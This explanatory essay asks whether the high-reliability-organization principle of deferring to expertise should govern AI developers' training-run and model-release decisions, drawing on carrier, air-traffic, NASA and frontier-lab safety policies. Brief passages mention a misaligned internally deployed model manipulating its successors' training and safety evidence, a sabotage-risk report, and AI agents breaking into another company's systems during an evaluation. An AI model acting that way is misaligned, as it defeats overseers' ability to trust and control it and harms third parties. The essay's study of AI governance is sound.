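# Deference to Expertise in Fast Operations and in AI Launch and Training Decisions

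## What deference to expertise is, and which decisions an AI developer makes

Deference to expertise means that when something goes wrong, or when work moves too fast for people to ask permission, the person who knows most about the problem decides, whatever their rank. Researchers drew the principle from field studies of high-reliability organizations (HROs), which run hazardous technology with very few serious failures. Examples include aircraft carrier flight decks and air-traffic control centres.

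Companies that build advanced AI models also describe their technology as hazardous. The stated purpose of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company makes decisions about its models, is to manage "catastrophic risks." But such a company makes many of its decisions over weeks, in meetings, unlike a crew on a flight deck. These include whether to start a training run (the long computation, on a very large number of chips, that produces a model) and whether to release the resulting model. People disagree about whether deference to expertise should apply to these decisions. Some think experts should make them too. Others think applying the principle here is a category error, because it grew out of fast operations and belongs to them. Some would let experts block a launch but not approve one, and others would have the company set a rule beforehand that ties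 test results to what happens next. Much of the dispute depends on what the original researchers saw, and in what kind of organization.

### The Berkeley studies

HRO research began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, with Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. Charles Perrow had argued in 1984 that accidents are a normal result of complex, tightly coupled systems. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the Berkeley project instead looked for organizations that were prone to failure but had not failed, and tried to find out how they managed it.

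The group chose three organizations: the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the Federal Aviation Administration's air-traffic control system, and Pacific Gas and Electric's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The work began with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS *Carl Vinson*. Managers from the other two organizations attended and came away feeling that they all faced the same challenges. After that, the researchers mostly watched. Roberts writes that questionnaires and formal interviews were of little value because both work only if the researcher already knows roughly what is going on, and no literature could have told them.

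Researchers have disagreed ever since about what counts as an HRO. Roberts uses criteria that Rochlin drew up in 1993. An HRO must be reliable for society to let it keep operating, and it must also deliver the service people expect. It cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more capacity. It hesitates to learn by trial and error, because it may not get another try after the first error. It manages its technology in real time, under circumstances it can foresee only in outline, and outsiders notice almost at once when its performance drops. An AI developer could plausibly claim to meet some of these criteria, but the real-time one is awkward to apply because it makes a running operation part of the definition.

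Roberts acknowledges two weaknesses in the research. Most of it selects on the outcome, because researchers pick organizations that they think are reliable, or ought to be, and then describe them. The original project also studied only parts of organizations. Flight operations are one activity on a ship that also navigates, handles weapons and feeds six thousand people, and the ship is itself a small part of the Navy. Roberts concedes that by looking only at the part, the team may have given a precise answer to the wrong problem. This second weakness is the more serious one for AI launches, because the fieldworkers were there to watch crews fly aircraft and controllers keep them apart, not to study whether the Navy should commission another carrier or whether the utility should have opened Diablo Canyon.

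### Five principles, and the fifth one's change of name

The version of HRO theory that most managers meet came later. In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld explained the reliability of these organizations by what they called collective mindfulness, a shared alertness that lets people notice small discrepancies and act on them before they grow. They broke it down into five processes. Weick and Sutcliffe, in *Managing the Unexpected*, restated the five for business readers, roughly as follows:

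- **Preoccupation with failure:** people report errors and treat each lapse as a possible sign of weakness elsewhere.
- **Reluctance to simplify interpretations:** they look at each event afresh and search for evidence against the convenient explanation.
- **Sensitivity to operations:** they follow the work minute by minute, as it is and not as the plan has it.
- **Commitment to resilience:** they build up spare skill and capacity, so that they can recover from what nobody foresaw.
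- **Deference to expertise:** in troubled times they hand the lead to the person or team that knows most about the problem at hand.

The 1999 paper called the fifth principle "underspecification of structures". Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of that paper, explains that Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed it, and that both names mean the organization deliberately puts expertise above rank so that decisions move to whoever has the relevant knowledge. The new name is much easier to remember, but the old one makes it clearer that hiring experts and listening to them is not enough, because the organization chart must also deliberately leave open who decides what.

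Definitions of deference to expertise differ on when it applies. Weick and Sutcliffe apply it to "troubled times" and unexpected events, and even then they warn only against using rank as the *sole* basis for choosing who decides. Roberts applies it to emergencies and high-tempo operations, and adds that decision making in routine operations is hierarchical. In the table of definitions that Lichtner and Westbrook (2019) compiled for students of health informatics, the principle has no such condition, and the people with the greater expertise handle the problem and decide, regardless of rank. Under that definition, the principle covers every decision an organization makes, including launches.

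Lichtner and Westbrook also retell a case, from a study by Aanestad and Jensen, in which the principle still applied in a slow project. A Norwegian hospital had introduced electronic patient records, went on printing them out for about three years, and then bought scanners to get rid of the remaining paper. Nobody expected much trouble, but it turned out that no one knew how many scanners the clinics needed, who should do the scanning, or whether the workflow had to change. The hospital worked this out through meetings, mapping workshops and a good deal of negotiation. Aanestad and Jensen saw deference to expertise in the search for "an appropriate mix of expertise". That is sensible practice, but it is weaker than the deference on a flight deck, because people consulted the right colleagues without anyone of lower rank taking over a decision from someone of higher rank.

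The best quantitative evidence in Lichtner and Westbrook's account that these practices work comes from a survey of nurses in 95 units across 10 hospitals. Units with higher scores for mindful organizing had significantly fewer medication errors and patient falls. This is a correlation, and the score covers mindful organizing as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of deference. Lichtner and Westbrook knew of no study that had introduced the practices into an organization and then measured the results. The case for deference to expertise therefore depends mostly on what observers saw in a few places, above all on aircraft carriers and in radar rooms.

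### Three modes of authority

In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini reported that the same people in the same organization work under three patterns of authority and switch between them as circumstances change.

In the routine mode, the organization is the bureaucracy it appears to be. Orders come down the chain of command, people follow standard procedures, and higher-ranking people settle disagreements.

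The high-tempo mode begins when the load rises, as when a carrier launches and lands aircraft at short intervals or a block of airspace fills up. People then defer to skill rather than rank. On the flight deck, officers take direction from senior enlisted specialists who rank below them but have spent years at the job. They do so mostly because events on deck can happen too quickly for appeals through a chain of command, as Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) explained in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*. They also found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck has the authority and the obligation to suspend flight operations immediately under the proper circumstances, without clearing it with anyone. His superiors may later review and even criticize the decision, but they do not penalize him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him publicly if he was right.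 A later study of two nuclear-powered carriers, *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations*, likewise found men at the lowest levels making important decisions.

"Deference to expertise" covers two cases. A sailor who stops flight operations because he has seen a loose tool on the deck need not have much expertise. Others defer to him because he has the information, and his authority extends only to stopping things. A chief who directs a junior officer through a difficult recovery draws on years of practised judgment.

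Air-traffic controllers work in the same mode. Each controller watches one sector, a block of airspace, on a radar screen. La Porte and Consolini found that when traffic builds up, colleagues, including supervisors, stand behind the controller to look for aircraft on converging paths and point them out. The controller keeps giving the instructions. A supervisor who took over would first have to work out where every aircraft is heading, and there is no time for that.

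In the emergency mode, by contrast, certain events, such as a fire on the flight deck, trigger a rehearsed response in which each person has an assigned role. The script already incorporates the relevant expertise, so the crew carries it out without working out who knows most about fires. Summaries of the research often miss this distinction. Roberts, for instance, groups emergencies with high-tempo operations and describes decisions as migrating to experts in both. The distinction matters for an AI developer because a company can have an incident plan with assigned roles without giving engineers the freedom to use their own judgment, or the reverse.

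Carriers are still formal places. Rochlin and colleagues call rank and hierarchy "the lubricant that makes the informal processes work": since everyone's standing is settled, nobody has to defend it, and the researchers rarely saw people hoard information or undermine each other. They also describe one planned decision on board, the schedule for the next day's flying. Officers from many units argue in person and over the phone about the trade-offs between the mission, training, maintenance and the handling of weapons and aircraft. Each presses his own demands on the others and resists any that would compromise his unit's safety. A direct order from above settles the matter only at a rare impasse. So in the planned decision the fieldworkers knew best, people who each knew part of the problem bargained with one another instead of leaving the choice to the top of the hierarchy or to a single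 expert. They bargained again every day and could see the results by the next evening, whereas no AI company launches models that often.

### Four decisions at an AI developer

Engineers overseeing an AI training run face decisions like those on a flight deck. *OPT: Open Pre-trained Transformer Language Models* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports that Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 processors over about two months, and that hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts. At times the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, rose sharply instead of falling. The engineers found that they could recover by returning to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the trouble, and continuing with smaller adjustments at each step. Somebody had to judge from the loss curve whether the problem was a temporary fluctuation, a hardware fault or a run that was going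 to fail, while the chips stood idle or did useless work. Such an event is an anomaly, something in a running system that its operators did not expect and cannot yet explain. The OPT anomalies put money and time at risk, but the same on-call engineer may also be the first to see a model in training do something unintended in its test environment, and must then make a judgment about safety.

Starting a training run, or resuming one after a halt, is another kind of decision. Suppose a company has just finished training a model that did alarmingly well on tests of hacking skill, and has a larger run scheduled for next month. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling the most dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not anyone plans to release it. So the company has to decide whether to go ahead on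 schedule, shrink the run, or build the safeguards first. It has weeks to decide, and people on both sides have good reasons. It can stop the run later, but by then the partly trained model will exist as a file that someone could steal.

A developer deciding whether to release a finished model has test results, but they may not settle the question. In February 2026 Anthropic had to determine whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a capability threshold that concerned the automation of AI research. It determined that the model had not, according to the change log to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). The change log adds that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and called for assessments more subjective than the company would like. Anthropic did not want to rely on those assessments alone, so it published a report on the risk that the model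 might commit sabotage. This is a rather different problem from a loose tool on a deck, because there was no emergency and the people making the determination had built the model themselves, yet they still had to make a judgment call.

The public usually hears least about internal deployment, the decision to put a model to work inside the company. Anthropic's policy treats this as a danger in its own right. A misaligned system (one that pursues aims its makers did not intend) in wide use at an AI company could have the opportunity to manipulate how its successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge their safety. The policy's clearest example is a model deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than earlier ones did, Anthropic commits to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining this. The model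 may already be in use by then, so the policy calls for later reports to review such deployments, describe how the company decided on them, and assess whether they still seem reasonable.

Responding to the anomaly requires an operational decision. Starting a training run, releasing a model and deploying it internally are planned decisions, which differ from operational ones in several ways.

| | Operational decision | Launch or training decision |
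|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds to hours | Days to months |
| Reversibility | Stopping is easy to undo: flying resumes, the run restarts from a checkpoint. A missed warning may be final | Mixed. A company can withdraw a model that it hosts itself, but cannot recall published weights or undo misuse |
| Who holds the information | One person or a small team at the screen | Many people in different departments, and on some points nobody |
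| How soon feedback comes | Almost at once, and usually plain | After weeks or years, and often ambiguous |
| Who bears the consequences | Often the crew, or the company's own equipment and budget | Users and the public, who have no part in the decision |

The comparison in the last row is the least exact, since air-traffic controllers do not sit in the aircraft they direct, and a nuclear plant's neighbours have no say in how its control room runs. The row on information probably matters most, because deference requires someone to defer to and works cleanly when one person can see what the others cannot. For a model release, the specialist in biological weapons knows one part, the security team another and the lawyers a third, and nobody knows how a hundred million users will behave until they have the model. Tempo, the feature that the HRO literature discusses most, explains why people on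 a flight deck defer to expertise over rank. It does not by itself explain how to decide when there is plenty of time and the knowledge is divided among many people.

### Who formally decides

The three developers have each published a framework that says, with varying clarity, who makes the planned decisions.

At OpenAI, executives make deployment decisions after internal experts advise them. Under version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Its recommendations, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, range from approving deployment to asking for more evaluation or stronger protections. Company leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. This process starts before deployment for models at the "High" level, which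 could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and during development for models at the "Critical" level, which could open up new ones. OpenAI has since added a Frontier Governance Framework, and ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies, was logging revisions to it in July 2026.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the company's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues critique its methods. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member whose job is to implement the policy. These two make the final determination on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. Of the roles in the three frameworks, the officer comes closest to a specialist with formal power over the decision. The section on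 procedures does not cover what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic set up to hold it to its mission, normally learn of the decision after the two have made it. The one exception is when the case for going ahead relies heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that its own models add comparatively little to dangers that other developers' models create anyway. In that case, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. This moves authority upward, away from the technical staff, which seems reasonable because machine-learning researchers have little special expertise in whether a company may excuse its own risk by pointing to its competitors. In some cases outside reviewers also examine the report and publish their views, but they have no vote.

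Google DeepMind's position is less clear. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in version 3.1 of 17 April, sets out protocols for severe risks from its most capable models. According to ConductAtlas' page *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the developer must prepare a safety case, a reviewable argument that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level, and an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve it before the model becomes generally available. The phrase does not identify the body. Google (2026) partly answers this in its own update on AI responsibility, which says that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases and that an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, complements the launch forums. Frontier Risk, in its commentary on version 3.1, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*,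 welcomed most of the changes but found the new governance section thin and still dependent on the company's internal judgment. As Google describes it, the forum approves releases, so it is unclear who decides whether to start a training run.

The companies' public policies give much less attention to anomalies in a live system. The governance section in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties and gives staff a protected channel for reporting breaches of the policy, but it names nobody who may halt a misbehaving run. A version from about May 2025 promised internal safety procedures "for incident scenarios", but the current governance list has no such item. Anthropic's published plans from October 2024 include a rapid response to newly discovered jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its restrictions), with escalation to human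 reviewers for hard cases. Those plans concern models already in users' hands, and Anthropic labelled them non-binding. OpenAI's first framework, the Beta version that version 2 replaced, came closer by having the Safety Advisory Group maintain a fast-track process for emergencies. That process still relied on a committee, and the passage of version 2 that assigns roles covers only the advisory group, the leadership and the board. Presumably all three companies have on-call rotas and internal instructions that tell an engineer what she may shut down without asking anyone first. If so, their public rules are least clear about who is in charge in the part of their work that most resembles a flight deck.

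## The view that experts should decide launches and training runs too

The obvious objection to letting experts decide launches and training runs is that an AI company has time to consult its executives. Officers on a flight deck defer to the specialist because they have no time to ask the captain, whereas an AI company has weeks. One answer is that lack of time was never the only reason to defer. Evidence gets shorter and tidier as it passes up through layers of management, and each layer can add mistakes. The executive who approves a model may therefore know less about its dangers than the evaluators who tested it, even after many meetings. If so, the company should let the evaluators decide. The writers who supply these premises mostly stop short of that conclusion, so the case for it combines premises from several of them.

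### Companies where experts deferred to authorities

Weick and Sutcliffe open the 2007 edition of their book with seven organizations that let a small problem grow into a large one. Intel sold Pentium chips that made wrong calculations, Coca-Cola brought out a new formula that set off protests, and at the Bristol Royal Infirmary too many children died during heart surgery. In each case, they write, "experts deferred to authorities". They say this in one sentence without going through the cases, so it is closer to an interpretation than a finding. Still, the chip and the drink were product releases, so they resemble an AI launch more than anything the Berkeley team watched on an aircraft carrier does.

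Their explanation of the principle does not mention speed. They say that errors at the top of a rigid hierarchy combine with errors lower down to create a problem that is bigger and harder to understand, and that HROs avoid this by pushing decisions "down and around" to the people with the most expertise. They also argue that HROs are not too exotic to learn from, because all organizations hold beliefs about their hazards, write rules based on those beliefs, and accumulate small events that do not fit them. They describe HROs as working in settings that change quickly, with imperfect understanding and pressure to choose well on too little information, then ask, "But whose environment isn't like this?" An AI developer could accept that description of its launches, except for the quick change.

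Their main example in that edition is a planned decision that went wrong. In May 2000 a crew in New Mexico set fire to part of a 300-acre site to clear it of fuel for future wildfires. The fire escaped, burned 48,000 acres and 235 homes, and did $1 billion of damage. At three in the morning, with most of his crew gone, the man in charge of the burn, Mike Powell, asked a dispatcher for twenty fresh firefighters. The dispatcher said Powell would have to wait for the dispatch supervisor, who came in at seven. Weick and Sutcliffe treat this answer as the failure of deference.

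An earlier mistake is more relevant to training runs. Weeks before the burn, Powell rated its complexity as low to moderate, using a scale that someone had posted on the internet by mistake. The correct scale would have given moderate to high, and Powell was not qualified to direct a high-complexity burn. The agencies had plenty of time to check, but they put the wrong person in charge. Weick and Sutcliffe count this as an error of simplification, but someone who wants experts to decide training runs could reasonably cite it as support, because a burn is also a planned choice to start something that may be hard to stop.

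Weick and Sutcliffe also warn about too much deference. When Paul Gleason, a renowned firefighter, took over the burn, the others may have stopped watching the fire closely because they assumed he would notice anything wrong. They call this a "remote possibility", but it's easy to imagine the same thing happening at an AI company where staff trust a respected safety lead to catch every problem.

In the 2015 edition, Weick and Sutcliffe take cases from banking, museum curating, fingerprint identification and car manufacturing. They begin with Washington Mutual, an American savings bank that regulators seized in September 2008 after it had lent heavily to people with poor credit. In 2003 its compliance staff reviewed 270 loans from its subprime lending business and found 40 percent unacceptable because of a critical error. The chief risk officer, James Vanasek, tried to limit lending without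 proof of income, failed, and resigned. His successor, Ron Cathcart, told the chief executive that a regulator was about to downgrade the bank. The chief executive said that he didn't like to hear bad news, and left before Cathcart had finished replying.

The bank had plenty of time to decide, since its lending strategy ran for years. Its risk staff understood the risk but could not act on it. Of Weick and Sutcliffe's cases, this one comes closest to what critics fear at an AI developer, where executives might release a model over the objections of their own safety staff. But it is only one bank, and they chose it because it had failed. Risk officers elsewhere may have objected just as strongly to lending that turned out fine.

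In the preface to the same edition, Weick and Sutcliffe ask readers not to confuse the organizing they describe with organizational design, and say that much of it amounts to workarounds for flawed formal designs. This makes the principle harder to apply to AI developers. A developer that wrote "the safety team decides on releases" into its governance policy would be changing its formal design rather than working around it, which may be a good idea but is not what Weick and Sutcliffe say they are describing.

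### The Columbia board's benchmark

The best precedent comes from spaceflight, where NASA's senior managers approve each launch in a formal review. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) judged NASA against a benchmark of traits taken from HRO theory and Perrow's theory of normal accidents. The Board thought neither theory entirely appropriate for understanding the accident, but it found HRO theory "extremely useful in describing the culture that should exist" in human spaceflight. Critics later attacked this choice of benchmark.

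One of the traits was the ability to centralize or decentralize decisions as appropriate, which the Board called the hallmark of an HRO. It judged that NASA could not do both at once. Detailed rules from the centre covered every contingency anyone had imagined, but when a team of engineers with the right expertise pushed back during Columbia's flight, managers could ignore them. NASA had told the Board in its first briefings that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem," but the Board found that this was not true in practice.

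The Board also gave evidence that planned reviews lose information in the way Weick and Sutcliffe describe. It wrote that people abbreviate and simplify a report more the higher it travels in a hierarchy. Foam had broken off the fuel tank on an earlier flight, and the reviews before later launches either repeated old reassurances about it or left it out. Managers had time to ask about the foam, but it no longer looked like a problem when the subject reached them.

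For a better model, the Board turned to three organizations that use specialists to control planned decisions:

- **Naval Reactors** is responsible for the design, testing and maintenance of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion plants and for training their crews. The nuclear Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident.
- **SUBSAFE**, which the Navy began two months after it lost the submarine *Thresher* in 1963, certifies that submarines are safe to dive. A program manager cannot relax a requirement without the approval of the people who own it.
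- **The Aerospace Corporation** follows Air Force rockets from design to countdown and sends the Air Force a formal letter stating that a rocket is ready for launch. The Board put the failure rate of these launches at 2.9 percent, against 14.6 percent for commercial ones.

The last comparison is suggestive, but military and commercial launches may well differ in ways other than who checks them. The Board concluded from all three that technical and safety engineers should own the process of setting, maintaining and waiving technical requirements, with a voice "equal to yet independent of Program Managers". This gives specialists real authority over slow, planned decisions, which makes it the strongest precedent for deferring to experts on AI launches.

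The evidence also supports only a narrower view. In all three organizations, specialists own the requirements, while somebody else decides whether to use the machine. The fleet operates the ships within limits that Naval Reactors sets, and the Aerospace Corporation's letter goes to the Air Force, which runs the launch program. A developer that copied this arrangement would let its safety specialists decide which tests a model must pass and whether to waive one. Executives would still decide whether to release a model that had passed.

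### Strategic decisions in computer firms

Kathleen Eisenhardt's *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989) compared how fast the top managers of eight microcomputer firms made major strategic choices while the industry was changing rapidly. The fast teams used more information than the slow ones and weighed more alternatives.

The fast teams also settled arguments by what Eisenhardt called "consensus with qualification". The managers first tried to agree. If they couldn't, the chief executive and the vice-president whose area the decision most concerned decided, taking account of what the others had said. Slow teams tended to hold out for agreement or wait for a deadline to force the issue. Consensus with qualification gives the relevant specialist part of the authority over a planned decision, and the faster firms also performed better.

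A study of eight firms in one industry cannot show that the rule caused the better performance, and the firms were trying to sell computers, not to avoid a catastrophe. The specialist was a senior executive, and the chief executive still took part in the decision. An AI developer would also have to decide which vice-president is the relevant one. A launch concerns the head of product at least as much as the head of safety, so the same rule could give the decision to either.

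### The principle in AI writing

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich brought research on high-reliability organizations (HROs) to AI researchers in a short paper, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). He lists the fifth principle under its old name and interprets it broadly to mean that every team member can make decisions related to their expertise and anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations. He concludes that people and AI systems should together form a highly reliable organization, that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot be reliable, and that the AI should monitor the human team for signs of overconfidence or inattention and be able to stop work.

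The second lesson does concern deployment, but Dietterich is discussing the organization that uses the system. His example is face recognition at 15 public events in South Wales, where police caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms. A police force could probably handle that by having people check every alarm, but an officer with a body camera confronting a person believed to be armed could not rely on such checks. Dietterich does not say who at a developer should decide on a release. His closest recommendation is for AI systems that can identify the limits of their own expertise and send each problem to the right human.

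Raymond Arnold asked more directly what AI companies could learn in his LessWrong post *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, which he calls "rough notes from a shallow dive". The post reproduces a summary of *Managing the Unexpected* that includes two pieces of advice that are hard to follow together at an AI company. One is that managers should put people with deep expertise "in charge of relevant major decisions", and the other is that managers should "focus on operations, rather than strategy". Whether to release a model is a major decision and also among the most strategic a company makes.

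Context removes most of the conflict. The sentence just before the first piece of advice is about who knows best what to do in a crisis. If the major decisions are the ones made in a crisis, the expert runs the crisis and launch decisions stay with whoever made them before. Someone who prefers the broader reading could reply that "operations, rather than strategy" is advice about what managers should pay attention to, and that managers who attend to how a model behaves will want the people who have tested it to choose. That is a fair reading of the second phrase. But the first phrase is a summarizer's wording, and when Weick and Sutcliffe introduce the principle in 2007, they write about decisions on the front line and use flight operations as their example. The two phrases are therefore not enough support for moving launch decisions to experts.

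Arnold also had doubts. HROs attempt roughly the same thing over and over and learn quickly from mistakes, whereas AI research has much slower feedback, and some of the principles seemed to him to suit tactical jobs more than research companies. He guessed that deference to expertise would carry over, but expected it to be complicated, because the people best at designing AI may lack the habits of mind that safety requires. He thought designing new aircraft might be a closer match for AI research than flying them, and he was curious about Admiral Rickover, a driving force behind the Navy's nuclear safety program, which the Columbia board had held up to NASA as a model.

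He also found a hospital program that introduced HRO practices and then measured the results, evidence that the survey literature on health care had lacked. Serious safety events, meaning departures from the standard of care that did patients more than minimal harm, reportedly fell to zero over nine years. Arnold found this hard to believe. Staff had to report the events and specialists had to decide which ones to investigate, so some of the fall may reflect how people counted them. Even if the result holds, it comes from patient care, which is operational work, and the program changed many things at once.

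More recent AI papers still tend to apply the principle only when something has gone wrong. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025), which applies HRO ideas to organizations made up of AI agents, describes respect for knowledge over hierarchy "during critical situations". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code for researchers that includes "deference to expertise in crises". This means adapting quickly to surprises and involving whoever has the relevant knowledge, which is less than letting that person decide.

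*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, points against this view. According to the paper, high-reliability organizations spread responsibility for safety widely but assign accountability for decisions clearly. It recommends bringing critics and "pathological thinkers" into development to look for worst cases. This gives experts a large part in planned work but not the final choice.

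### Calls from inside and outside the laboratories in 2026

Who may stop a launch had become an urgent question by the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every developer publish who inside the company can stop training or deployment, and who answers for going ahead. The decision would belong to a named person with defined authority and enough seniority to be meaningfully accountable, and someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision would challenge it beforehand. The decision-maker is chosen for accountability rather than knowledge, so an expert could hold the job, but the proposal does not require one.

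Their observation that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions does help the case for experts. Earlier decisions can make the release inevitable, they write, such as which training environments the staff filtered, which evaluations they ran, and which incidents they classed as minor. Technical staff presumably make many of these decisions already. If so, a developer that wants to act on expert knowledge could give specialists clear authority over them, and it might matter less who signs the final approval.

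The best-known statement by laboratory staff that year was the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). Its signatories warn that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They ask only that the US government support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They do not ask for a say over launches or training runs, either for themselves or for their companies' safety teams.

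Press coverage made the letter sound stronger than it was. Gold (2026) opened a CNN report, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, by saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. The blogger thezvi, who endorsed the letter and printed its full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, described it more accurately as a request to prepare mechanisms for future coordination, with no call to change the pace now.

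The signatories on the copy with 1,171 names include senior leaders such as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Amodei already makes the final call on Anthropic's risk reports together with the Responsible Scaling Officer. The signatories say they are going to the government because competition presses every company and every country not to slow down alone. In a comment beside his signature, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." Safety experts who took over a company's launch decisions would face the same competitors as the executives they replaced. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved, but he did not say who inside each laboratory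 should run them.

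## The view that this is a category error

People who want experts to decide AI launches treat them as slower, larger versions of the decisions specialists make on a flight deck. A critic could answer that a launch is a different kind of thing, and that applying the principle of deference to expertise there is a category error. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the idea of a category error familiar in 1949 with a story about a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and asks where the university is. The visitor has misunderstood what sort of thing a university is, so showing him more buildings won't help.

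The objection to deferring to experts on AI launches is similar. Deference works on a flight deck because the decisions there have certain features. If a launch decision lacks those features, there is no reason to expect deference to work for it.

The view that deference to expertise does not apply to AI launches is stronger than the claim that it applies but works less well. A deck crew landing aircraft at night in heavy rain sees less than a crew at noon, and its specialists probably make more mistakes, but the sensible response is more training and better lights, not having the captain direct aircraft. Likewise, if the weaker claim is right about AI, a developer should improve its evaluators, give them more time with the model, and keep deferring to them. If the stronger claim is right, the evaluators would be the wrong people to decide even after those improvements.

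The critics of HRO theory wrote about spacecraft, ferries and chemical plants, so anyone making the stronger claim about AI developers has to build it from their arguments. Some of these arguments concern the conditions under which researchers saw deference work, and others concern who has the right to accept a risk on other people's behalf.

### The conditions under which researchers saw deference

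La Porte and Consolini found the three modes of authority in organizations where, by their account, leaders gave priority to both safety and performance, and everyone agreed on this. People there knew "almost everything technical about what they are doing", and the technical processes had become stable and well understood. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) used this description to criticize the theory in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They argued that most hazardous organizations are not like that, so practices that worked there may not carry over.

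Agreement on goals matters because it leaves only technical questions, which experts can answer. When everyone on a ship wants the aircraft down safely, the person who knows most about landing aircraft can say what to do. Leveson and colleagues point out that La Porte and Consolini observed carriers in peacetime, when a ship could cancel flying in bad weather without major consequences. In wartime the ship serves a larger military plan, and safety may no longer come first. A chemical plant faces a conflict between production and safety every day, because it exists to make chemicals and it would be safest not to build it at all.

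An AI developer looks more like the chemical plant. The developer's managers may sincerely say that safety comes first while staff get a different message. Before the Columbia accident, NASA's managers also said that safety came first, while shuttle employees had a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the space station.

Nearly complete knowledge matters because it makes the expert's answer dependable. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), a related paper by three of the same four authors, puts the space shuttle at the opposite extreme from a carrier. According to the paper, the shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could lead to its loss, though some had a backup. At any time, more than 3,000 NASA waivers let it fly with possible problems that engineers had not completely resolved.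 Foam had been coming off the fuel tank for two decades, and nobody fully understood why. Developers probably understand a large AI model even less completely than NASA understood the shuttle, because they train it instead of designing it part by part and learn what it can do by testing it.

Stable processes let people learn from experience. Leveson and colleagues write that air-traffic control had stayed essentially the same for thirty years and that carrier aviation had seen only a few major changes in about seventy-five years. AI developers replace their models within months, so what an evaluator learned from one model is less useful for evaluating the next.

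Leveson and colleagues also think that local decisions are safe only where they do not interfere with each other. Controllers can decide locally because designers divided the airspace into sectors and kept aircraft well apart, so a mistake in one place seldom spreads. They contrast this with the ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. They draw on the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's analysis, in which different people made the decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers, the timetable and the ship's operation. Each decision may have been correct in its own context, but the people making them did not know how they would combine.

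Deferring to the expert in each department would not have prevented this, and a launch could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer's security specialists clear a model because they assume users cannot connect it to other software, while the product team, which knows the customers best, is planning to let them do so.

The same problem can affect a decision to stop. A sailor can safely abort a landing on a carrier because there is usually little other traffic around it. A pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy airport may fly too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and Leveson and colleagues report recent near misses of this kind. They would still let the pilot break off the landing, but they want the airport to change its procedures or runways so that the two aircraft cannot meet.

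HRO research itself gives the critics some support. Roberts lists "management by exception" alongside deference to expertise among the early findings. Under this arrangement, managers handle strategy, leave operational decisions to people closer to the work, and step in only when they see something about to go wrong. Roberts acknowledges that the fieldworkers studied parts of organizations. Under management by exception, nobody in those parts was deciding strategy. Deference to a deck chief during a difficult recovery is therefore poor evidence about who should make strategic decisions.

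### How much those conditions prove

The critics' conclusion is milder than a charge of category error. Leveson and colleagues say only that HRO practices might not carry over to other organizations or, more weakly, might be much harder for them to adopt. They also accept that people on the spot must decide when time is short, provided those people have trained responses or information about the whole system.

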